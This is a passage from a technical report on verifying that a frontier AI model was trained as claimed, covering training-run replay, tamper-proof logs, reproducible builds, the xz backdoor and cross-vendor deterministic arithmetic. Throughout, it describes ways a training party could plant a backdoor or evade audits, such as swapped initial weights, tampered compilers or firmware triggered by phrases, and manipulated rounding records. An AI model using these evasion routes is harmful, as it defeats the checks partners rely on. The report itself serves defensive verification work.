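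Replay exposes false entries about the calculation. If the training party records a step size of 0.0001 but used 0.0002, the replayed weights will not match the originals. But a replay can't show who asked for a change, why they wanted it or where a document came from. The partners have to trust whoever records those facts, so it shouldn't be the people under suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data the developer used and where it came from. In a joint project, another member could run the server that supplies the training data and keep its own list of what it sent. The training party then could not omit a batch from its record without contradicting that list.

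If the training party supplies the initial weights as a file, it could pass off a model that already has a backdoor as a random starting point, and every later step would still replay correctly. Shavit suggests requiring trainers to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the verifier can generate them too. Having partners each contribute part of the seed can also prevent any one of them from choosing it.

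Chip firmware could create part of the record by hashing the weights during training, as Shavit proposed. It has to do this at random times, because the training party could swap in other weights just before a scheduled hash. The chip can sign each hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for a receipt before continuing. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, and relies on later inspections to find the damage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this kind of logging is one to five years away and that it would add some security even on existing chips.

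Liu and Sharma instead rely on software that runs on the trainer's own computers, and they disguise its code to make it hard to alter. They have to assume the trainer can't break this disguise, which is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models but much less so against a government. For a joint project, records from several members' equipment seem safer, because a tamperer would have to falsify all of them in the same way.

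### How much storage the record needs

Checkpoints take up most of the space. Wan and colleagues note that Adam's values need six times as much memory as the weights. If a weight takes 2 bytes, Adam's values take another 12, usually 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of the two averages Adam keeps. At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes 14 terabytes, and a thousand checkpoints take 14 petabytes. Sending one checkpoint to a partner over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 19 minutes, and sending all thousand would take 13 days.

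The rest of the record is small by comparison. A 32-byte hash for each of 350,000 steps comes to about 11 megabytes. At 4 bytes per token, a data set of 33 trillion tokens takes 132 terabytes, about as much as nine checkpoints, and the project has to keep the data anyway.

Saving the training state frequently need not slow training much. ByteDance's system saves it at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. But that system is designed for recovering from failures, which requires only a recent copy, while a replay record must also keep older copies.

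The easiest way to save space is to keep fewer checkpoints, but each replay then has to cover a longer segment. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, reduced storage by a factor of 1,996 by keeping evidence every 2,000 steps rather than at every step. With a thousand checkpoints, checking one segment takes about 0.1% of the original computing. Keeping only a hundred shrinks the record to 1.4 petabytes but raises the computing for each check to 1%.

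A developer could also store only the differences between one checkpoint and the next. The differences must be exact, since even a small compression error would give the replay a different starting point. This would probably save more space on the weights, which may change only slightly between checkpoints, than on Adam's average of recent gradients, which loses more than 99% of its old value within 50 steps. A simpler way to save space is to leave out the 2-byte copy of each weight, which the replaying party can usually regenerate by rounding the more precise copy. That reduces the checkpoint from 14 terabytes to 12.

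If replay is exact, the project can also save full checkpoints only occasionally and store just hashes in between. The replaying party can then check a segment whose starting state is missing by replaying from the last full checkpoint and using the hashes to confirm that it has reached the right state. The step-by-step hashes that Donaghy and colleagues released allow this within each segment. Under approximate replay, the recalculated state has a different hash, so the missing states cannot be recovered.

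*SciCheck* saves space by selecting the segments to be checked before training ends. Once a tree's root is on the ledger, a random draw picks some segments from that part of the run, and the trainer deletes the others. This is a poor fit where tampering is a concern, because if a partner becomes suspicious of a particular week two years later, that week's checkpoints may no longer exist.

Even very open projects publish, and perhaps keep, less than an exact replay would need. The K2-Horizon group has released 380 checkpoints for its six models, along with logs from 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. The largest model accounts for 68 of the checkpoints. Even if all 68 came from pretraining, they would be more than 200 billion tokens apart on average. That spacing is useful for studying how a model develops, but it leaves very long segments to replay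 between checkpoints. The largest model's final weights take 758 gigabytes, or 2 bytes per weight, while a full training state with Adam would take about 5.3 terabytes. Hatta points out that even a release that meets the highest standard of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, with raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, does not guarantee that someone else can rebuild the same weights bit for bit.

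## Did the software that ran match its source code?

A training record can contain the exact source code and compiled program without showing that the program was compiled from that source. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a chip carries out. The partners in a joint project would review the source, but the cluster runs the binary. If an engineer tampered with the server that compiles the code, the binary could slightly change the gradients whenever a certain phrase appeared in a batch, with no trace in the source. A replay with the same binary would make the same changes and produce the same weights.

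Attackers have already inserted malicious code into ordinary software during the build process. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, gives the example of the software company SolarWinds, whose customers installed the compromised version as a normal update with a valid signature.

### Building the same program twice

The usual defence is a reproducible build. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. Several parties compile the source on their own machines and compare hashes of the results. To avoid a mismatch, a tamperer would have to corrupt every machine in the same way.

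Builds that nobody has tampered with often differ too, most commonly because of timestamps. Many tools write the current date and time into the files they produce, so two builds a minute apart don't match. The standard fix is the setting described in Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, which gives every tool the same timestamp to write. The setting doesn't make the build install the software versions available on that date, so differences in versions need a separate fix.

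Binaries can also contain the name of the folder in which they were built. Debian (2025) fixed this problem in its package of PyTorch's audio library. Builders can agree on one folder or tell the compiler to leave the name out. Two machines may also list the same files in different orders, which can change the binary if the build combines files in the order listed. Sorting the list first prevents this. File permissions can differ between systems too, so Flit, a Python build tool, sets them to standard values (Flit, *Reproducible builds*).

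A different compiler version usually produces different instructions. Debian, a free Linux-based operating system, therefore saves a file with each package that lists the software used to build it, and a rebuilder installs the same versions. The hardware doesn't have to match. In *Reproducible builds*, the Debian Release Team expects rebuilders to have different processors, amounts of memory and kernel versions. But some software adapts to the machine that compiles it. Cournoyer (2021) found this in OpenBLAS, an open mathematics library, in *openblas builds not reproducible on different x86_64 machines*. The remedy is to specify the target processor.

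If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same corrupted binary. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could secretly insert a backdoor into programs, including new versions of itself, without any trace in the source. Diverse double-compiling is a check for this. A tester compiles the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the second result matches it bit for bit. The check needs the compiler's source code, which is a problem for closed compilers like NVIDIA's.

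### How much software can be rebuilt today

In May 2026, Levsen reported that Debian's rebuild server had reproduced 97.2% of the next release's packages for standard PC processors, with problems in 512 source packages. The same month, the Debian Release Team's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. The team's software now blocks new packages that don't reproduce and existing ones that stop reproducing, though maintainers can ask for exceptions.

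Debian also runs a stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, counts 36,485 packages (95.4%) as passing and 1,256 as failing. But Gevers (2026), of Debian's release team, points out that users need to know whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually use. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) adds that only a test of those binaries can show whether someone has compromised a build server. Likewise, the partners in a training project have to reproduce the particular files installed on the cluster, because it isn't enough to show that the code builds reproducibly.

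Python packages, which training software relies on heavily, are much less reproducible. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Their two tools built 68% and 57% of the releases, but only 15% and 19% of those builds were identical to the published files. Overall, each tool reproduced roughly a tenth of the releases.

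Most of the differences were harmless, such as the version number of the build tool. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores such differences, and it accepted 60% and 79% of the rebuilds that demonstrably started from the same source. This saves a lot of manual checking, but the partners would have to trust the rules about what to ignore. The study left out 1,731 releases with compiled components, the category PyTorch belongs to.

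A build that works today may not work in a few years. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a test of 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all once been reproducible. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies (other software that the build needs) caused three quarters of the failed builds. This is another reason for the training record to include the software itself.

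### The training software, layer by layer

A training program uses many layers of software, and outsiders can rebuild the upper ones much more easily than the lower ones.

| Layer | Can the partners rebuild it? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own code | Yes | Hash the Python files and compile the rest from reviewed source |
| PyTorch or JAX | Yes, with work | Build it themselves instead of downloading a finished package |
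| Kernels compiled during the run | Mostly | Compile them beforehand and allow no others |
| NVIDIA's cuBLAS library | No | Compare copies or replace it |
| GPU driver | In part | Rebuild the open part and compare copies of the rest |
| Firmware | No | Check the manufacturer's signature |

Most of the project's own code is likely to be Python, which needs little compiling, so the partners can compare hashes of the files. Its dependencies need more care. Cannon notes that packages on PyPI don't record which source code they came from. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 programs that download and install packages and found that only two checked the integrity of everything they downloaded. A joint project should therefore keep its own copies of the packages and check their hashes before every installation.

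The two main training frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, are open source. In 2021, two servers of Guix, a Linux distribution, produced different binaries from the same PyTorch source. *nnpack is not reproducible* (Courtès, 2021) traced the difference to a small mathematics library inside PyTorch. A script generated part of the library's code and numbered the pieces in an unpredictable order. Once Courtès had separated the library, PyTorch itself built reproducibly, and another developer fixed the script by changing two lines. This was the version of PyTorch for ordinary processors, whereas the version for NVIDIA's GPUs also contains many kernels compiled with NVIDIA's closed compiler. Partners could still compare their builds of the GPU version, but they would all be relying on that compiler.

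Both frameworks can also generate and compile new kernels while a training program runs. These kernels don't exist when the partners check the installed software, and they are often stored on disk for reuse. An engineer with access to that storage could swap one without changing the source code or the framework. The partners can prevent this by compiling the kernels in advance, comparing hashes, and setting the cluster to reject any others. The record must then also specify the autotuner's choices. On NVIDIA chips, a closed-source program does the last step of compilation.

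Nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild cuBLAS from source, and it does much of the arithmetic in training. The partners can each obtain a copy separately and compare hashes. This would reveal whether an engineer had altered the cluster's copy, but not whether NVIDIA had shipped a backdoor to everyone. Some members of an international project may worry about such a backdoor because NVIDIA is subject to American law.

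A joint project could replace cuBLAS with its own library, as DeepSeek's engineers did, or keep cuBLAS for the original run and use an open equivalent for the replay, such as the matrix multiplication that Yang and colleagues rebuilt. If a replay with the open code reproduces the recorded weights, cuBLAS must have calculated correctly on those batches, or any errors it made did not affect the weights. This is better evidence than testing the library on made-up inputs, because a backdoor might act only on certain data.

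NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but the part that training programs call directly is closed, as is the firmware that runs on the GPU itself. The chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, which makes the firmware hard for a project's own engineers to replace. AMD publishes most of its GPU software, including its matrix library, so choosing AMD's chips would shrink the closed part of the stack, but the firmware would remain and the project would still have to trust the chip.

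### What the xz backdoor would have got past

The backdoor in xz Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems, is a useful test of these methods. An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, the attacker released two versions with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key take control of some servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

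The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious program was in the public source repository, disguised as damaged files for testing compression. The script that extracted the program and added it to the binary was only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that Linux distributions download.

Rebuilding the binary from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because every rebuild would have run the same script and produced the same backdoor. The public repository lacked that script, so building from it would have produced a clean binary, and comparing that binary with the released one would have shown that something was wrong.

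Comparing the archive with the repository would also have turned up the script, but among many legitimate differences, because release archives for this kind of software normally include automatically generated files that aren't in the repository. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes a tool, VCAligner, that finds the exact version of the repository behind a release and sorts the differences into added files and changed ones, which someone still has to examine. The usual way of finding that version, by its label, failed for 15% of the 2,984 Python packages in the tool's test.

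None of these comparisons would have helped if the attacker had also put the script in the repository, which a maintainer could have done. Malicious source code can be built as reproducibly as benign code. The comparisons are still worth making, because the attacker presumably kept the script out of the repository to avoid other developers reading it there. A training project should build only from the repository its partners have reviewed. It should also ask for an explanation of every file that people can't read, since the disguised test files were in the xz repository, where anyone could see them.

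### Provenance and signed models

Build provenance is a statement, usually signed, of which source code and tools produced a binary. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used standard for it. The first build level requires only that the provenance exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

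Provenance takes much less work than rebuilding, but relying on it requires trusting the build service. It can also be misleading even when nobody has falsified it. Dietrich and White found that the SLSA statement for a Python package, freezegun 1.5.2, named the version of the source that had started the release process. That process updated the source before building the package, so a rebuild from the named version produced freezegun 1.5.1. For a joint project, provenance is most useful for identifying what the partners should rebuild.

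Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The Open Source Security Foundation's tool hashes every file of a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who later downloads the model can check that it hasn't changed since it was signed. The signature contains no evidence about the training. If an engineer swaps the weights before the project signs them, the swapped weights still get a valid signature.

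### From a verified binary to the one that ran

Suppose five partners compile the training software and all get the hash that the training party reported. They have checked the binary, but they have only the training party's word that the cluster ran it. An operator could start a different program, or start the right one and alter it in memory. In remote attestation, special hardware can sign a statement about which software a machine has loaded. The May report from Reproducible Builds describes Kettle, which uses such hardware to sign the provenance of a build.

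Replay can also close the gap. If a partner replays a segment with software it compiled itself and gets the recorded weights, what the cluster ran matters little, because the approved program produces the same result. This works only if the partner uses its own build, since replaying with a copy of the training party's software image checks the arithmetic but not the program. Replay also can't detect a program that trains the model correctly but secretly copies the weights elsewhere.

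### Hatta's criteria for reproducible AI models

Hatta wants to extend reproducible builds from software to whole AI models. The argument starts from copyleft, the licensing rule that anyone who distributes a program must also supply its source code. Copyleft is useful because people can build the program from that source. Nobody can learn what a model will do by reading its weights, so Hatta thinks the only possible audit is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed model. The paper sets out seven requirements:

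1. The developer lists every input in machine-readable form.
2. Training is deterministic, or the developer states in advance how much numerical difference is acceptable and how to test for it.
3. The developer either ties the model to specific, disclosed hardware and software or supplies replacements for the parts that vary.
4. Independent organisations repeat the work and publish hashes of their results.
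5. If an AI system modifies itself, a signed log records every change to its code, data and weights.
6. A system that rewrites its own training code keeps the process reproducible.
7. The cost is realistic.

Hatta considers the first five engineering problems at different stages of maturity. The sixth is a research goal that no existing system has been shown to meet, and the seventh limits how quickly anyone can impose the others.

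The third requirement is too weak for partners who fear tampering. A developer could meet it by naming the version of cuBLAS it used, which lets others repeat the calculation but not inspect it. The fourth is also too weak, because Hatta would accept organisations that only run the finished model and publish hashes of its outputs. Those hashes would confirm which model the organisations had, but not how it was trained.

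Hatta says that demanding full reproducibility of a trillion-weight model would make no sense for most developers at 2026 prices. Hatta suggests starting with small, specialised models and letting outside parties rebuild only parts of a training run.

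## Can a run be replayed on another cluster or another vendor's chips?

A replay on the training party's own cluster repeats that cluster's faults. If someone has altered the firmware so that the chips miscalculate slightly whenever a certain phrase appears, the chips will make the same errors in the replay, and the weights will match. The partners therefore want to replay the run on machines that the training party has never controlled. They may have fewer machines than the original cluster, and their chips may be of a different kind. One partner may own NVIDIA chips, another AMD chips, and a third chips made by a company in its own country.

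Replaying a run on the same type of chip in another data centre mostly requires good records and deterministic software. Switching to a different type of chip also requires special arithmetic, and the longest published test between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs lasted only 200 training steps.

### The same chips in another data centre

Cankaya's tests on rented A100 chips suggest that two GPUs of the same model do the same arithmetic wherever they are. Whoever replays the run needs the same software and has to divide the work in the same way, but can use fewer GPUs, since each one can work through several shares in turn.

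*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems for reproducible training. One of them, EasyScale, keeps the result the same when the number of GPUs sharing a batch changes. This adds less than 1% to the running time when the GPUs are all of one type, but 236% when they are of different types, in tests on image models.

### Why different types of chip disagree

Software can control the order in which it combines large blocks of a sum, but not what happens inside a chip's matrix unit, the circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds up the products. NVIDIA and AMD publish few details of how these circuits round, so researchers have had to work it out by running test inputs.

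*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found that two generations of NVIDIA chips add 16 products differently. Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the first eight products to the running total and then the other eight. Newer Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 at once. Suppose the first product is a million, the second is minus a million, the ninth is one millionth, and everything else is zero. On Ampere, the first two cancel and the result is one millionth. Hopper first lines up all the products with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit, so the millionth is lost and the result is zero.

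AMD's chips also differ from one generation to the next. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) report that with 16-bit inputs, the MI100 keeps extremely small numbers that its successors, the MI210 and MI250, treat as zero. They conclude that no software setting can make the matrix units of different devices agree. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) report the same problem between generations of NVIDIA chips in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*.

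A project can work around rounding differences between chips by avoiding the matrix units' floating-point arithmetic, or by using it only for sums that need no rounding. It can also record how the original chip rounded, or imitate that chip in software.

### RepOps: one set of rules for every chip

RepOps is the software library Donaghy and colleagues used to train OPEN-1B, the model they published in September 2026 for outsiders to audit. It follows the same rules on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs, and always adds numbers in the same order. But a fixed order alone does not guarantee identical results, because chips also differ in other ways.

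Many chips can calculate a × b + c in a single operation that rounds once, or they can multiply, round, add and round again. The results can differ. For example, 1.01 × 1.01 is exactly 1.0201. If results are rounded to three digits, subtracting 1.02 in a single operation gives 0.0001, but rounding the product first gives 1.02, so the answer is 0. Compilers choose between the two methods differently on different chips. RepOps avoids this difference by always rounding twice.

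Apple's GPUs treat subnormals, the smallest numbers a format can represent, as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors normally keep them. RepOps matches the least capable chip by setting them to zero everywhere.

Division can also cause a mismatch. To average gradients, an ordinary processor divides by the number of shares, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit. OPEN-1B's training code always multiplies by the reciprocal. Chips also approximate functions such as the exponential differently. RepOps therefore correctly rounds the results of the most important ones, according to Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, which describes a tool that runs finished models with the same library.

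Random numbers need their own rule because each type of chip has its own generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on each. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on the chip or on how many processes share the work.

These rules seem to exclude the floating-point matrix units, which probably explains much of the slowdown. OPEN-1B recovers some of the speed by using 8-bit integers for most of its matrix multiplications. Adding integers needs no rounding, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as the total doesn't overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them. Each GPU processed 16,384 tokens at a time, so sums over those tokens are well within the limit.

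### How one device replays a cluster's step

The replaying device needs the same data in the same order. In an ordinary data loader, the order can change with the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single sequence of 4,097-token text windows before dividing the data among machines. Three random-number generators determine the sequence. One picks the source of the next document (such as web pages or code), another orders the files within each source, and the third orders the documents within each file. The generators' seeds depend only on fixed properties of the run, so a laptop produces the same sequence as a cluster.

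For most of the run, each training step used 1,152 windows. Each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches of four windows. The GPUs were in six servers of eight, and the gradients were added up in three stages:

1. Each GPU added the gradients from its six small batches.
2. The eight GPUs in a server exchanged their gradients and added them in numerical order.
3. The servers combined their totals in pairs. Servers 1 and 2 formed one pair, 3 and 4 another, and 5 and 6 a third. The first two pairs then combined, and the third joined them at the end.

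A single device can repeat this by doing each GPU's work in turn. It processes the first GPU's six batches, then the second's, and adds each result to a running total for that server. When it finishes a server, it either stores the total or combines it with an earlier one, following the same pairing. It never has to hold all 48 gradients at once, and it can keep the totals it is not using on disk. At the per-GPU speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server, an H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step that took the cluster 28 seconds.

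The fixed pairing slows communication between servers, much more at some cluster sizes than at others. With two servers, adding up the gradients took 1.13 times as long as with NVIDIA's standard software. With four it took 1.59 times as long, and with six it took 3.54 times as long. Six servers are so much slower because six is not a power of two, and the leftover pair needs extra rounds. A project that plans to replay its run would therefore do better to arrange its servers in groups of two, four, eight and so on.

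### What OPEN-1B cost

OPEN-1B's 80,957 training steps took 27.8 days on 48 H100s. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with PyTorch, using the same model design and data. PyTorch ran in bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in training.

| Software and number format | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 217,500 |
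| RepOps, 8-bit integers, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |
| RepOps, bf16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |

On one server, RepOps was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch with 8-bit integers and 12.2 times slower in bf16. On six servers, the 8-bit version was about five times slower. The gap narrowed partly because the network between the servers was slow, which slowed PyTorch more. A frontier cluster has a much faster network, so the single-server figure is probably a better estimate of the slowdown there.

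Hashing the training state took about six seconds per step, or a fifth of the step time on the full cluster. With hashing included, the released run was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Most of the hashing time should be avoidable, because the software copied the data off the GPUs before hashing it. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPUs instead.

The 8-bit format probably also made the model worse. It is the more likely cause of the roughly 0.2-nat gap between OPEN-1B and the PyTorch version, because there is no obvious reason why adding numbers in a fixed order would harm a model. That gap is large at this stage of training. If OPEN-1B's error had kept falling at the rate Donaghy and colleagues measured, closing the gap would have taken about five times as much data.

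The format also made training less stable. In an early attempt, the software learned the spacing between 8-bit values along with the weights. After about 2,000 steps, the spacing grew so wide that rounding errors swamped the weights in the first part of the model, and the gradients there became enormous. Recalculating the spacing from the weights at every step fixed this and took only 2% more time. The usual remedy, rounding up or down at random, would have required RepOps's counter-based generator inside the optimizer.

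### Has anyone checked RepOps?

The cluster stopped and restarted several times, which provided a partial test of replay, though only on the same cluster. Each time, training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, and Donaghy and colleagues compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt. Their paper explains how to replay a step on a single device and supplies the software, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that it doesn't report any replay on a different number of devices.

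Partners would also want to read the code. Donaghy and colleagues released their training code but call RepOps proprietary. Gensyn's earlier announcement, *Verde*, links to a public demonstration of the library. The company's repository for a later tool, which runs finished models, contains both open-source and proprietary components. A partner may therefore be able to run RepOps but not inspect all of it.

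If RepOps is closed source, a replay that uses it would have the same weakness as one that uses NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library. One company wrote the versions for all the supported chips, so results would match across chips even if the shared rules contained a flaw or backdoor. Before relying on RepOps, a joint project should ask for the source code, or for rules precise enough that a partner could write its own version. If the two versions produced bit-identical results, the partners would no longer have to trust a single supplier.

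### Exact sums on AMD and NVIDIA chips

Rhyner and colleagues got matching results on AMD and NVIDIA chips with much less overhead by training with 4-bit numbers. Their method, CertiSum, still uses the chips' fast matrix units, but keeps a result only if the calculation provably needed no rounding.

In the format they use, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Before scaling, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Counted in halves, the values are whole numbers up to 12, so a product is at most 144. The chip adds the products in a 32-bit floating-point format that can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If the products' absolute values add up to less than that, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever order the chip adds them in. If every block had the same scale, the chip could always add about 116,000 products without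 rounding. When the scales differ, the limit is lower because some blocks' products are much larger than others'.

Adding up the sizes of all the products would take about as much work as the original multiplication, so CertiSum first calculates an upper limit that takes less work. Suppose it has to multiply the row (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 1, 2). The numbers in the first row add up to 6 and the largest number in the second is 4, so the products can't add up to more than 24. The true total is 12, but 24 is low enough to show that the sum is safe. The software collects these figures once for each row and reuses them for many sums. If the first limit is too high, it tries tighter ones, and if those are also too high, it recalculates the sum exactly by a slower method.

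In tests on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fit in the available 24 bits. But the quick check rarely works for attention or weight gradients, so CertiSum goes straight to the slower method for those operations, which account for 46% to 68% of the arithmetic in the matrix multiplications.

Rhyner and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B, an existing model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. They used one GPU of each type and then four. The error was identical at every step, and so were the final weights and optimizer values. With the vendors' standard 4-bit software, the errors on the two chips differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1% and sometimes by up to 20%.

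They also changed the arrangement of the AMD chips every 40 steps, going from one GPU to four, then two, then four, then two, and dividing the work differently each time. The results still matched a run on one GPU exactly. Without CertiSum, the results diverged in the first step after the first change. CertiSum numbers blocks by their position in the whole matrix rather than by the GPU that holds them. It also adds the GPUs' partial sums exactly and rounds only at the end.

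On the AMD chips, CertiSum made training steps 12% to 61% slower than the same 4-bit training without exact sums, or up to 77% slower with smaller batches. With larger batches, it was still at least as fast as ordinary bf16 training. Steps also took 16% to 22% longer on source code than on web text, mainly because of the checks and the exact recalculation.

CertiSum looks much less computationally demanding than RepOps, but its comparison between vendors ran for only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens, while OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion. A frontier developer would also have to be willing to train in 4 bits. Rhyner and colleagues expect the method to work with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but more of the sums would fail the quick check and need the slow one.

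### Recording how each number was rounded

An earlier method, from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), let each chip calculate in its own way and kept a record of the rounding. Differences between chips first appear in the last few digits, so most of them disappear if both parties calculate with extra digits and then round those digits off.

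Sometimes, though, two nearly equal numbers fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose the trainer's chip gets 1.23499 and the auditor's gets 1.23501. Rounded to three digits, these become 1.23 and 1.24, so a difference of 0.00002 grows to 0.01. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record whether it rounded up or down. The auditor then rounds the same way and also gets 1.23.

The auditor can't copy every rounding direction the trainer used. If the trainer gets 1.22999 and rounds up to 1.23, while the auditor gets 1.23001, copying "up" would give 1.24. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its number is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise tells the auditor to round normally. This works as long as the difference between the two chips' results is smaller than a known limit.

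Srivastava and colleagues calculated in 64-bit precision and rounded to 32 bits after each layer. They tested three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti) in every combination of trainer and auditor. They trained an image model with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. In every case, the auditor got exactly the trainer's weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

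The record is too large for a frontier run. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. Even so, the compressed record for GPT-2 took at least 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of 33 trillion tokens would need more than an exabyte, about 80 times the size of a thousand checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. A larger model would need far more, since each token passes through more and wider layers. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, so nearly all of the record is unnecessary, but nobody knows in advance which entries will be needed.

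The record also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the model. A trainer that knows the auditor's type of GPU can find the numbers where the auditor would follow either choice. With n such numbers, it could choose among up to 2ⁿ versions of the model, all of which would pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't let the trainer plant a backdoor of its choosing, because it must still use the approved data and settings. They leave open what else a trainer could achieve this way, and how to extend the method to training on many GPUs. RepOps and CertiSum don't allow this choice, because each calculation has only one acceptable result.

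### Imitating one chip on another

Srivastava and Boneh later worked on Hawkeye, in which the auditor's computer imitates the original chip's matrix unit, including its rounding. Hawkeye therefore needs no rounding record. The original run can use its normal software at full speed, but the auditor has to know which type of GPU it used.

Badash and colleagues studied how matrix units work by giving them sums whose answers each depend on one hidden detail. To measure precision, for example, they added 1, −1 and a tiny number, and made the tiny number smaller until it vanished from the answer. Other tests showed the order of addition and how the chip treats digits that don't fit. They used the results to imitate the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations, and the imitation matched the real chips on all 100,000 random 16-by-16 blocks of numbers they tried.

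The imitation took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple laptop processor, several hundred thousand times as long as an H100 would take at its peak speed. At that rate, replaying one step of OPEN-1B would take about seven months. Badash and colleagues made little effort to optimise their program, and suggest that a version using integer arithmetic on a GPU would be much faster.

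A real program also performs many other operations. Cankaya built an imitation of a whole forward pass through a language model with 4 billion weights. It copies the order in which the software combines blocks, the places where the compiler merges a multiplication with an addition, and the chip's approximations of functions such as the exponential. For these functions, Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input. Cankaya also catalogued which kernel the cuBLAS library selects for each matrix size. The results for the model's feed-forward layers exactly matched those from four types of NVIDIA GPU, and a test of an attention layer found no differences among 71 million numbers.

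Replaying a training step would also require imitating the backward pass, the exchange of gradients between GPUs and the optimizer, which nobody has done. The reconstruction of cuBLAS by Yang and colleagues provides some of the knowledge needed, but it still uses NVIDIA's own matrix units, so another processor would have to imitate those too. Khattak and colleagues built software models of three generations of AMD matrix units and checked them against the chips with 10 million sets of random inputs. The original run has to avoid atomic additions, because they happen in a random order that no imitation can recover.

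### Which chips and models remain untested

| Source | Method | Chips | Largest test | Burden on the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Same rules on every chip | Trained on NVIDIA; replay software also covers Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 5 to 7 times slower |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Exact sums | AMD and NVIDIA | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 12% to 77% slower than other 4-bit training |
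| Srivastava and colleagues | Rounding record | Three NVIDIA types | 117 million weights, fine-tuning only | 1.2 to 1.4 times slower, with a huge record |
| Badash and colleagues | Imitation | NVIDIA on an ordinary processor | Single matrix multiplications | None |
| Cankaya | Imitation | NVIDIA on an ordinary processor | Forward pass, 4 billion weights | Recording the set-up |

Nobody has published an exact replay of a frontier-scale training run on another vendor's chips. None of these methods has been tested in training on Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips, which some members of an international project might prefer. The type of hardware can change a model's output. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares the protein model AlphaFold 3 on TPUs, GPUs and CPUs, and reports that the same seed can lead to a different top prediction.

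The training tests also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which are especially sensitive to rounding. With exact arithmetic, each token should go to the same experts on every chip, because the experts' scores would be identical. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results across hardware for a frontier mixture-of-experts model, but only for inference, not training.

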